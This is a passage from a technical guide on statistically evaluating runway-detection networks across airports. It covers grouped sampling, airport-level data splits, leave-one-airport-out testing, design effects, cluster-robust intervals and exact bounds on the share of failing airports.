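- One draws 50 from the full list of 1,000. The expected number of failures is five, and the chance of missing the problem country altogether is below 1%. K is 50 in every useful sense, even though the failures are all in one place.
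- Another draws five countries at random and then ten airports in each. Half the time the problem country is among the five and the estimate is 20%. Otherwise it is 0%. The sample is worth five independent draws, because all ten airports in a country give the same result.
- The last stratifies by country and draws five airports in each of the ten. Exactly five fail every time, so the estimate is always 10%.

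Stratifying works this well only if the developer can test in every country. A developer who cannot should treat the country as the unit when calculating precision, and report both counts ("50 airports in 5 countries") with an interval for each. The same applies to a convenience sample, because there was no random draw to make the airports independent. An interval from such a sample depends on assumptions whichever unit is used.

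Choosing a grouping is harder, because grouping airports by country, terrain type or imagery supplier produces different, overlapping groups. International standards for markings should make national differences smaller than in the example, but there seems to be no published measurement of how similarly a runway network performs at two airports in the same country. Until there is one, it seems sensible to try each plausible grouping and report the widest interval. If the claim extends to countries not on the list, the country is the sampling unit, regardless of how the developer sampled the airports.

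### When the next airport is of a different kind

The one-in-eleven argument requires the airports to be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Airports are exchangeable if reordering them leaves the joint distribution of their results unchanged. In symbols, (X₁, …, X_{K+1}) has the same distribution as (X_{σ(1)}, …, X_{σ(K+1)}) for every reordering σ, where X₁ to X_K are the results at the tested airports and X_{K+1} is the result at the next one.

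Drawing airports from a list without replacement gives results that are exchangeable but not quite independent. If 164 of 1,000 airports are failing and the first one drawn is among them, the chance that the second is also failing drops from 16.4% to about 16.3%. Eleven airports in one country can also be exchangeable, despite everything they share, and the eleventh then has a 1 in 11 chance of being the worst. That probability is not guaranteed if ten of the airports are in France and the eleventh is in Japan.

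In the population of 200 large and 800 small airports, a developer who tests only at large airports will find a failure rate of around 2%. A customer who then flies to a small airport faces a 20% chance of failure. Testing at more large airports would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not help the developer estimate the failure rate at small ones.

If the developer has tested both large and small airports, the airports only need to be exchangeable within each group. If 2% of large airports and 20% of small ones fail, the expected share of failing airports for a customer with 10% large and 90% small airports is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%. This adjustment can't be made for a group with no tested airports, so it can't be used to apply LARD 2.0 results to small airfields.

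Even a well-chosen split does not give a reliable error estimate when the new places differ too much from the training data. When Linnenbrink and colleagues applied their forest model to a new region, every form of cross-validation they tried underestimated its error, including the one they recommend. The estimates were more accurate when they counted only places whose satellite and climate readings resembled the training data. A developer could similarly screen new airports by runway width, surface, markings and terrain, and make no claim about any outside the tested range. But this check covers only the features the developer measures, and a neural network may rely on others.

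## Splitting data by airport and testing on the airports left out

The developer has to divide the data by airport, and should do so before anyone looks at the images. Choosing the test airports at random does not help if their data are also used to develop the network.

### Assigning whole airports

1. Give each airport on the cleaned list one permanent identifier.
2. Draw the test airports at random and record the random seed, so that others can repeat the draw.
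3. Divide the remaining airports between training and validation.
4. Put every frame in the same set as its airport, whatever its runway, approach, date or image source.
5. Store the test images where the people training the network cannot open them.

The order matters because a developer who has seen the frames may be tempted to move a difficult airport into the training set. Of the three invented airports described earlier, only C was failing, so moving it to training would have left a test set with no failures.

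Bougacha and colleagues split the LARD 2.0 airport list roughly in half, using one half for training and the other for testing. Users of the dataset must set aside validation data from the training half themselves. If they choose images at random, their validation score will measure performance on airports the network was also trained on.

### What a random split by frame does to the scores

If a developer puts a random fifth of all frames in the test set, about 96% of the test frames from a video of an approach would have a training frame a sixth of a second before or after them. LARD 2.0 has no consecutive frames, but it has up to five renderings of each camera pose, each from a different source. If all five passed the quality checks, 99.8% of test images would show a view that is also in the training set.

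No one seems to have published a comparison of the two kinds of split for runways, but self-driving car researchers have made several. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a team from Chalmers University of Technology and the company Zenseact studied networks that map the nearby road from camera images. In the popular nuScenes dataset, about 80% of validation samples were within 5 metres of a training sample. The best camera-based network's average precision fell from 72.7 on the standard split to 26.2 when the team trained and tested it on separate areas.

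The standard split kept each drive in one set, so it resembles holding out whole approaches at airports that are in the training data. A random split by frame would be an even easier test.

When the team trained on four times as many frames from the same drives, the score rose by up to 24.9 points on the standard split but by at most 0.7 on the separate areas. A large gain from denser frames is therefore a warning sign. Another is a correct prediction of something the camera cannot see, as when one network drew road edges that were completely hidden in its images.

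The leak can be hard to spot if each network has its own test set. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, trained driving networks on the standard split of the NAVSIM benchmark and on a split with separate training and test areas. When they scored each network on its own test set, the three networks that used cameras or lidar lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points out of 100 on the new split. When they compared both versions of each network on the same 7,941 scenes, the loss was 3.4 to 6.1 points. A baseline with no sensors lost 1.5 points, so some of the loss probably came from other differences between the training sets.

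The network with the largest loss had a gap of 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same place and 0.7 points elsewhere. Its complete failures, which matter more for a safety claim, rose from 5.4% to 10.6% of scenes, while its average score on the other scenes barely changed.

An earlier study removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in performance there, but it tested on partly re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated this with recorded scenes, two networks lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. They did not test whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes, so there is some doubt about how far it applies to synthetic runway images.

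Runway developers could use the same design. They would withhold one approach at each of twenty airports, then train one network on the other approaches to those airports and another on an equal amount of data from different airports. Testing both networks on the withheld approaches would show how much training on an airport improves performance there. Because both would be tested on the same approaches, differences in difficulty between airports would not explain a gap in their results.

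### Leaks that survive the split

Splitting data by airport can still leak information between the training and test sets. The simplest check is to calculate the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame. Any distance under a few kilometres is worth checking, since it could indicate a duplicate entry or a neighbouring airport. A camera approaching one airport may also capture another. The developer should then put both airports in the same set or discard the frames that show both. Searching for near-identical images across the sets finds videos that were added to the collection twice under different names.

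Simulators can reuse buildings and ground textures at many airports, which can make simulated airports more alike than real ones. Distance checks will not detect this reuse.

Augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, is harmless if the developer splits the data first and then alters only the training images. Networks that prepare the data also need to be trained without images of the test airports. Lindén and colleagues, in their experiments with cars, used unlabelled photographs to train a network to make simulated scenes look real. If a runway team did this with photographs of its test airports, the appearance of those airports would enter the training images even without any labels.

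Pretraining is harder to check because most developers start from a network that someone else has already trained on a large image collection. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this makes the whole collection part of development. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained it to recognize everyday objects in several visual styles. Training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on new styles, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Most of the performance apparently came from ImageNet rather than from the images in those styles used for training.

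*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes copies of the test images from different images in a similar style. If the pretraining data include a photograph of a test airport, that airport is not strictly unseen. Photographs of runways at other airports do not invalidate the test, but the developer no longer knows how many airports the network has learned from. Most teams cannot search a collection of billions of images, so they should at least name the collection they used.

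### Leave-one-airport-out

A fixed test set is expensive when there are few airports. With twenty, setting aside five leaves fifteen for training and gives only five results. Leave-one-airport-out uses every airport for both purposes:

1. Remove all data from one airport, a.
2. Train a network on the other K − 1 airports, with settings fixed in advance.
3. Test it at airport a and record the failure rate.
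4. Repeat with a new network for each of the other airports, then average the K failure rates.

In symbols, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/K) Σₐ pₐ(f₋ₐ), where pₐ(f₋ₐ) = (1/mₐ) Σᵢ L(f₋ₐ, zₐᵢ).

Here f₋ₐ is the network trained without airport a, zₐᵢ is frame i at that airport, mₐ is the number of frames there, and L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Every airport has equal weight, however many frames it has. To estimate the share of failing airports instead, the developer counts how many of the K failure rates exceed the threshold and divides by K.

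Training K networks can take too long. Leaving out a group of airports at a time means training fewer networks. The options compare as follows for LARD 2.0's 260 airports.

| Method | Networks to train | Airports in each training set | Airports tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out one airport at a time | 260 | 259 | 260 |
| Leave out ten groups of 26 in turn | 10 | 234 | 260 |
| One fixed split in half | 1 | 130 | 130 |

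Ten groups seem a reasonable compromise, since each network still trains on 90% of the airports. Using very few groups can give unstable results. The Chalmers team also left out groups of city districts in nuScenes, where only two groups were possible. One mapping network beat another by 21.8 to 19.3 on the first group and lost by 20.9 to 23.2 on the second, though their averages were almost equal.

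### What the average estimates

Leave-one-airport-out testing on K airports produces K networks. Developers usually deliver none of these and instead train a final network on all K airports, which leaves no unseen airport to test it on.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, distinguish the expected error of one trained model from the average error of models that the same method would produce from different training sets. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the average error, for training sets of the size that remains after holding out a fold. If K airports are drawn independently from the target population, leaving out one at a time estimates the average performance of networks trained on K − 1 airports.

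The missing airport usually matters little when K is large, and tends to make the estimate slightly pessimistic. The averaging can matter more. Suppose eight in ten training runs produce a network that fails on 2% of frames at unseen airports, and the other two produce one that fails on 20%. The average is 5.6%, which matches neither kind of network's failure rate, and the developer would not know which kind they had.

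A fixed test set avoids this problem because the developer can test the same network that will be used in flight. However, that network cannot be trained on the test airports. If the developer later retrains on all the airports, the tested network will again differ from the one used in flight.

### Why the K results are not independent

With K = 20, any two networks share 18 of their 19 training airports, and each test airport is also a training airport for the other 19 networks. One odd airport, perhaps with mislabelled corners, could therefore worsen nearly all the results.

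Let σ² be the variance of a single airport's result and γ the covariance between the results at two airports. Bengio and Grandvalet's formula for the variance of the average then becomes

Var(p̂) = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) γ.

The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second shrinks only if γ does. Suppose K is 20, a single result has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between results is 0.1. The true standard deviation of the average is then 3.8 points. The usual formula, which divides the observed variance by K, would give about 2.1 points.

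Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data, including one that estimates γ and corrects for it. The proof is short for leave-one-airport-out. Let μ be the expected result at an airport. The square of one result has expected value σ² + μ², and the product of two different results has expected value γ + μ². Matching the formula above requires a weight of 1/K on the average square and (K − 1)/K on the average product. Those weights add up to 1, so μ² remains. Removing it requires weights that add up to 0, so no weights can do both. Bengio and Grandvalet also rule out estimators that use anything other than squares and products.

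Something that affects all K results in the same way looks the same as a different true average. Repeating the procedure with other groupings of the same airports does not help, because the repeats are not independent.

The theorem does not imply that the error is always large. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations, the covariance between groups mattered little when the sample was large and well behaved, but it contributed about as much as σ² when the data contained outliers. A developer cannot be sure which case applies.

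With a fixed test set, the same network is tested on every airport. If the developer drew the test airports independently, their results are independent given that network, and the usual variance formula applies. The confidence bounds in a later section therefore assume a fixed test set. Leave-one-airport-out testing is still useful during development, particularly for finding airports where the network performs poorly.

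### Choosing a model uses up the airports

Leave-one-airport-out scores are also a natural way to choose between versions of a network, but the chosen version's score is then too good, as with any validation score used for selection. Suppose thirty versions all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each measured rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the thirty will appear to fail about 5.9% of the time. Versions tested at the same airports tend to have similar errors, so the failure rate would usually be understated by less than this.

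When to stop training is also a choice. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes saving a candidate model every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run, then choosing among the hundred candidates using only data from the training domains.

One remedy is nested cross-validation, in which the developer leaves out each airport in turn for testing and runs a second leave-one-out among the rest to choose the settings. With 20 airports and 30 versions, this takes 20 × 19 × 30 = 11,400 training runs before any retraining. The developer can use far less computation by reserving a fixed set of test airports, choosing the settings by leaving out groups of the others, and evaluating on the test set once.

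Researchers in domain generalization, the study of learning from several data distributions (domains) to perform well on new ones, have compared ways of making this choice. In runway work, each airport would be a domain. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of experiments with nine training methods and seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and applied three selection rules. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training on new domains, including those in Terra Incognita, a dataset of animal photographs from cameras at four locations.

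| Data used to choose the network | Average of seven datasets | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld images from the training domains | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| Entire training domains, left out in turn | 63.8% | 46.2% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 52.7% |

Selecting models on the test domain gave the highest scores, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method. It raised scores by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, which is probably the closest of the seven datasets to the airport problem because its domains are places, even though they evaluated each method on the test domain only 20 times and did not allow early stopping.

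Selecting models on an entire left-out domain did worse than selecting them on random images from the training domains. Most of that difference comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, and without it the gap is less than one point. Most of the datasets also have only four domains, so removing one for testing and another for selection left just two for training. A runway developer with a hundred airports would lose only 1% of them by setting one aside for selection, so this result is weak evidence against leaving out airports.

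DomainBed's best-known finding is that, under any one selection rule, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Yu and colleagues have since proposed testing each trained network on several new domains instead of one. If the domains are airports, a network that suits one by luck is less likely to suit thirty. In one of their comparisons, testing on several domains cut the advantage of choosing a network on the test data from 1.26 points to 0.72.

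Later work has not settled which rule is best. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, found no consistent advantage from leaving out entire domains, but cautioned that this does not show that the rules are equivalent. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports that choosing networks by their performance on a held-out training domain missed networks that did better on the test domain.

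Some researchers still select models using data from the test domain. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends this as realistic, because few practitioners would deploy a model without trying it on some data from its new setting. That defense is reasonable for a developer adapting a network to one known airport, but the airport is then no longer unseen.

For runway networks, the disagreement matters because a poor rule may pick a mediocre network. The final test remains valid under any rule that doesn't use the test airports to choose the network.

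### LARD 2.0's "leave-one-out" experiments

The "leave-one-out" experiments in the LARD 2.0 paper are the ones mentioned earlier, which leave out image sources, not airports. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors: five on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The last had the best average score, which suggests that a variety of image sources helps. A detector with one source left out scored higher in only one case, when the one trained without Google Earth images was tested on Flight Simulator images.

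Splitting the airports in half provides evidence about unseen airports. In a separate experiment, a detector trained on the first half had an average precision of 69.7 on the second half, or 96.7 if a predicted box only has to overlap the true one by half. The published scores pool about 130 test airports, but the dataset and trained detectors are public, so anyone could calculate a failure rate for each airport without training another network.

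## Computing the effective sample size of images grouped by airport

Once a developer has a failure rate for each test airport, they can calculate how precise the average of those rates is. Software that treats every frame as independent will report far too small a margin of error. The correct calculation also uses the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar frames from the same airport are.

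### The variance of an average over K airports

Suppose a developer draws K airports independently at random and tests m frames at each. Let y_ai be 1 if the network fails on frame i at airport a, and 0 otherwise. Let τ² be the variance in failure rate between airports, and ω² the average variance of outcomes within an airport.

Assume for now that frames at the same airport share its failure rate and are otherwise independent. The average over one airport's m frames then has variance τ² + ω²/m, since more frames reduce only the part that comes from within the airport. Averaging over K independent airports divides both parts by K:

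Var(p̂) = τ²/K + ω²/(Km).

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between airports:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + ω²).

If v is the total variance, then τ² = ρv and ω² = (1 − ρ)v. Substituting these, with n = Km, gives

Var(p̂) = (v/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With n independent frames, the variance would be v/n. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

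n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, calculates the effect for ρ = 0.01. The standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples) grows by a factor of 1.04 with 10 patients per group, 1.41 with 100 and 3.3 with 1,000. With the same ρ and 14,000 frames per airport, the factor would be about 12.

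### Why n_eff levels off at K/ρ

As m grows, the 1 in the design effect becomes negligible and n_eff approaches K/ρ. More frames from the same airports cannot raise it past that limit.

The table applies the formula to two test sets. The first is the Daedalean team's 200,000 real frames from 14 airports, treated as if they were all test data. The second is an assumed half of LARD 2.0, with about 55,000 frames from about 130 airports. Bougacha and colleagues give a figure of 53,610 for their test set, but that counts labelled runways, and one frame can show several. Both calculations assume equal numbers of frames per airport.

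| ρ | n_eff, 200,000 frames from 14 airports | n_eff, 55,000 frames from 130 airports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,390 | 10,500 |
| 0.1 | 140 | 1,270 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 259 |
| 1 | 14 | 130 |

An n_eff of 28 means the 200,000 frames estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 28 frames from 28 different airports. At ρ = 0.1, the LARD 2.0 half has about a quarter as many frames but nine times the effective sample size. The figure of 10,500 is probably too high, because renderings of the same camera pose resemble each other more than the model assumes.

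At ρ = 0.1, another 200,000 frames from the same 14 airports would raise n_eff by about 0.04, while one more airport would raise it by about 10. Reaching 90% of the limit takes 9(1 − ρ)/ρ frames per airport, which is 81 when ρ is 0.1 and 891 when it is 0.01. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* similarly advises that the number of classrooms or hospital departments usually matters more than their size.

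It is hard to say which row applies to runway networks, because nobody seems to have published ρ for one. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in education research lie between 0 and 0.20, but that range may not apply here, because pupils in a class are not much like frames of a runway.

### The average failure rate and the share of failing airports

The limit K/ρ equals the number of airports, K, only when ρ is 1, so the effective sample size for an average failure rate is usually larger than K. But a claim about the share of failing airports has exactly K observations, whatever ρ is.

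In an invented population, the network fails on 0.5% of frames at 95% of airports and on 30.5% of frames at the other 5%. The average failure rate is 2%. The variance between airports is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.30² = 0.0043, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a mean of 2% is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so ρ is about 0.22.

For an average estimated at 2% from 55,000 frames at 130 airports, the naive standard error is 0.06 percentage points. The design effect is about 93, which reduces the effective sample size to about 590 and multiplies the standard error by the square root of 93, or 9.6, to 0.58 points. A developer who ignored the airports would report a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 2.1%, when it should be about 0.9% to 3.1%.

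Now suppose the developer wants to estimate π, the share of failing airports, with a threshold of 10%. The true value is 5%. Let Z_a be 1 if airport a is failing and 0 if it is not. The estimate is the average of K such values, and its variance is

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/K.

The number of frames does not appear in this formula. The design effect gives the same result, because every frame at an airport has the same value of Z_a, so the intraclass correlation of Z_a is 1 and n_eff is K.

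With 130 airports, the standard error of π̂ is 1.9 percentage points. If the developer mistakenly used the n_eff of 590 instead, the standard error would appear to be 0.9 points, or 0.09 points with all 55,000 frames.

If the failing airports fail on 15.5% of frames instead of 30.5%, ρ drops to about 0.09 and n_eff rises to about 1,470. We can then estimate the average failure rate more precisely, but π is still 5% and the developer still has 130 verdicts, so the standard error of π̂ remains 1.9 percentage points.

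Vets have a similar problem with animals on farms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* uses these animals as an example of grouped data. Testing more cows on each of 14 farms improves an estimate of the proportion of infected cows, up to a point, but an estimate of the proportion of infected farms is still based on 14 farms.

The mistake is most serious with few airports. At ρ = 0.01, the 14-airport set has an n_eff of 1,390, but if runway perception failed at 5% of airports, a random sample of 14 would include none of them about half the time.

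### Estimating ρ

The usual way to estimate ρ is to separate the two variance components. Let s² be the variance of the K observed failure rates, calculated by dividing by K − 1, and let ω̂² be the average variance within airports. Since s² also includes some noise from the limited number of frames, the developer subtracts it:

τ̂² = s² − ω̂²/m, and ρ̂ = τ̂²/(τ̂² + ω̂²).

The three invented airports described earlier had failure rates of 2.5%, 5% and 30%, with 1,080 frames each. The standard deviation of these rates, s, is 15.2 percentage points and ω̂² is 0.094, so ρ̂ is about 0.20. When airports differ very little, τ̂² can come out negative, and developers usually then set it to zero.

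Another option is a beta-binomial model. It assumes that the airports' failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the number of failures at each airport is binomial given that airport's rate. The developer chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The average rate is then α/(α + β), and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). This model handles unequal frame counts easily and can't produce a negative ρ.

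It also estimates the share of airports above any failure-rate threshold, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A beta distribution with the same mean and ρ as the invented two-group population puts only about 3% of airports above a failure rate of 20%, when the true share is 5%. Counting the failing airports does not require assuming a shape.

Both methods estimate ρ badly when there are few airports, because they estimate τ from only K failure rates. For the three invented airports, the interval for τ given earlier implies that ρ is between about 0.06 and 0.91 and n_eff is between 3 and 48. Even these ranges assume that failure rates are normally distributed. The estimate also attributes too much variation to the airport if the failures at C all came from one descent into low sun.

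Rare failing airports cause a worse problem. Suppose a developer tests 14 airports from the two-group population, with about 14,000 frames at each. Half of such samples contain no failing airport. In those samples, every airport's failure rate is close to 0.5%, ρ̂ is close to zero, and the design effect seems to be about 1. The developer would conclude that all 200,000 frames count as independent and that the average failure rate is almost certainly between 0.4% and 0.6%, when it is 2%.

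Developers can guard against this by reporting n_eff for several plausible values of ρ, as in the table above. For medical trials, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends care with design effects when samples are small or outcomes are rare, and suggests simulation as an alternative. A runway test of a good network has both problems, because it samples few airports and the network makes few errors.

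### Unequal frame counts and traffic weights

Pooling all the frames gives an airport with twice as many frames twice the weight. If airport a has m_a frames, a general formula in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* reduces in this case to a design effect of

1 + ρ(Σₐ mₐ²/n − 1).

With many frames, n_eff then approaches K_w/ρ instead of K/ρ, where

K_w = (Σₐ wₐ)² / Σₐ wₐ²

and the weight w_a is the number of frames, m_a. This is Kish's formula for the loss of precision from unequal weights. K_w equals K when the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise.

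If one of the 14 airports supplied half of the 200,000 frames and the other 13 shared the rest equally, K_w would be 3.7 and, at ρ = 0.1, n_eff would fall from 140 to 37. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) similarly say that a sample of 25 large groups and 15 tiny ones is better thought of as having 25 groups, and that one with 5 large groups and 15 tiny ones effectively has 5.

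The simplest remedy is to calculate each airport's failure rate and average the rates with equal weights. This brings K_w back to K, and a claim about the average airport requires it anyway. Airports with few frames have noisier rates, but this usually matters little once each has about a hundred varied frames.

Traffic weights are harder to avoid because the failure rate for an average landing depends on them. Suppose 10 of 130 test airports have 300,000 landings a year each and the other 120 have 30,000 each. If the developer drew the airports with equal chances and wants to estimate that rate, K_w falls from 130 to about 43. The same loss applies to an estimate of the share of landings at failing airports. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the failure rates, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. Drawing airports with probability proportional to their traffic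 would avoid the loss.

### Robust standard errors and resampling whole airports

A developer can calculate a standard error without estimating ρ at all. A cluster-robust standard error adds up the deviations from the overall average within each airport, then squares the totals:

SE² = (K/(K − 1)) · (1/n²) · Σₐ [Σᵢ (yₐᵢ − p̂)]².

If the frames at an airport tend to fail together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the squared total is large. When every airport has the same number of frames, the formula simplifies to s²/K, where s is the standard deviation of the K airport rates, so the standard error is s/√K. For the three invented airports, this is 8.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if all 3,240 frames were independent.

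The alternative is to resample whole airports, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw K airports from the test set at random, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the frames from each airport drawn and calculate the average failure rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

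Resampling individual frames would reproduce the naive standard error, because it would treat frames from one airport as interchangeable with frames from any other.

With many similar airports, the two methods give nearly the same interval, but with only three, neither is reliable. The robust method usually extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With three airports, that interval would contain the true average only 81% of the time, even if the airport rates were normally distributed. Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom corrects for this by extending the interval 4.3 standard errors either side. The interval for the three airports then runs from −25% to 50%, which is valid under the normal assumption but too wide to be useful.

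When K is 3, the bootstrap has only 27 equally likely ordered draws. One draw is all airport A and another is all C, each with probability 3.7%, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest observed rate to the highest, 2.5% to 30%. This interval looks more reasonable than the t interval, but it can never extend beyond the observed rates. If the airport rates had a symmetric distribution, such an interval would contain the true average only 75% of the time.

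When a sample of 14 airports from the two-group population contains one failing airport, the t interval runs from about −2% to 7.3% and the bootstrap interval from 0.5% to 6.9%. Both contain the true average of 2%. When the sample contains no failing airport, both intervals are extremely narrow and miss the true average. A nominal 95% interval from either method would therefore contain the true average only about half the time. With 130 airports, the t interval would contain it about 90% of the time.

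MacKinnon and colleagues say there is no number of groups above which robust standard errors are always reliable, since 20 can be enough in favourable cases and 200 may be too few in unfavourable ones. One dominant group is especially harmful. In a simulation they describe, with 201 groups and half of the data in one of them, a test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time did so almost half the time. Studies of American company law can come close to this imbalance, because about half of all US incorporations are in Delaware.

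They recommend leaving out one group at a time to see how much the estimate changes. This can reveal a dominant airport, and it gives a more reliable standard error when groups are unequal. Removing C from the three invented airports lowers the average from 12.5% to 3.75%. For regression models, they generally prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every group and randomly flips the sign of its deviations, but three airports allow only eight sign patterns. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) also proves that a common version of this method can fail in arbitrarily large samples if the data have very heavy tails.

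Exact bounds on the share of failing airports avoid some of these problems, because they don't use the observed spread to estimate the uncertainty.

### Clustered errors in language model evaluations

Researchers who test language models have recently begun to address the same problem, since their questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated robust standard errors for real results on three such tests. The last column below is inferred from the other figures by solving the design effect for ρ, assuming the groups in each test are the same size.

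| Test | Questions | Groups | Robust error divided by naive error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, so its implied ρ barely affects its standard error. With 423 frames per airport, as in the assumed half of LARD 2.0, the same ρ would make the standard error about six times as large.

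Miller also considers asking a model the same question repeatedly, which is similar to taking more frames at one airport. In one example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice then reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the formula above, ρ is 1/3, so n_eff cannot exceed three times the number of questions.

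Miller recommends comparing two models by analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Runway developers can do the same with two networks tested at the same airports. Subtracting one network's failure rate from the other's at each airport gives K differences, and dividing their standard deviation by √K gives the standard error of the mean difference. If both networks have equally variable failure rates with a correlation of 0.5, this paired analysis halves the variance compared with treating the two results as unrelated. Developers may therefore need far fewer airports to determine which network is better than to measure how good either one is.

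Researchers still mostly publish scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and gives a test with 20 questions as one example. If each airport counts as a data point, nearly every runway dataset described so far has fewer than that.

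### Variation in light and weather within an airport

A developer might object that counting airports is too strict. A runway at dawn can look more like another runway at dawn than like itself at noon, so 26 approaches to one airport in different conditions should provide more evidence than a single observation.

This is correct for the average failure rate, and n_eff already allows for it. Variation within airports increases ω², which lowers ρ and raises n_eff above K. If ρ were 0.1, using K as the effective sample size for an average would understate the evidence tenfold.

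But light and weather mostly change from one approach to the next, and hardly at all during 90 seconds of descent. The assumption that frames at an airport are otherwise independent is therefore too generous. Researchers have derived design effects for three levels of grouping, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* reviews. With b approaches per airport and f frames per approach, the variance of the average becomes

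Var(p̂) = τ²/K + η²/(Kb) + ω²/(Kbf),

where η² is the variance between approaches to the same airport and ω² now covers only the variation within an approach.

At 540 frames per approach, the 200,000 frames from the 14 airports would come from about 370 approaches. If 10% of the variance came from airports, 30% from approaches and 60% from frames, the effective sample size would be about 126, slightly below the 140 from the simpler formula. If the airport made no difference and approaches accounted for 40% of the variance, the effective sample size would be about 920. Even in this most favourable case, light and weather help the developer much less than the number of frames suggests.

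Varied approaches to an airport make its verdict more reliable, but 26 approaches to one airport still add only one verdict to the estimate of the share of airports that fail. A low ρ does not show that failing airports are rare. In the version of the invented population with a ρ of 0.09, one airport in twenty had a failure rate 31 times that of the others.

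## How many test airports a bound requires

Exact bounds on π, the share of failing airports, remain valid even when a sample contains no failing airport. They require that the network stay fixed during testing and that the K airports be drawn at random from the target population.

### When every tested airport passes

A randomly drawn airport passes with probability 1 − π, so all K airports pass with probability (1 − π)^K. If all K do pass, the developer can rule out any π that would have made this result very unlikely. With a cutoff of 5%, the largest π that remains satisfies (1 − π)^K = 0.05, which gives the bound

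π ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

For large K, the bound is close to 3/K, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. It does not depend on the number of frames. The bound is 19% for 14 airports and 2.3% for 130.

The 95% confidence in such a bound describes the test, not π itself. If the true share of failing airports were above the bound, a test of this size would find at least one of them at least 95% of the time. A test of 14 airports is much less likely to detect a smaller share. If the share were 5%, the test would find no failing airports about half the time (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49).

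The table gives the number of airports needed for several bounds.

| Bound on π | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more test airports, but making the bound ten times tighter requires about ten times as many.

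A developer should also check how often a good network would pass. If the true π is 1%, a test of 59 airports that allows no failures will reject the network 45% of the time. The developer could allow one failure and test 93 airports, which lowers the chance of rejection to about 24%.

Bougacha and colleagues reserved half of LARD 2.0, about 130 airports, for testing. That half could support the 2.3% bound, but only for the busiest airports.

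### When some airports fail

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If x of the K airports fail, the upper bound is the value of π at which x or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(K, i) πⁱ (1 − π)^(K−i) = 0.05,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i airports from K. With x = 0, this is the formula for no failures.

| Failing airports found | Upper bound, K = 14 | Upper bound, K = 130 |
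|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 29.7% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 46.6% | 5.9% |

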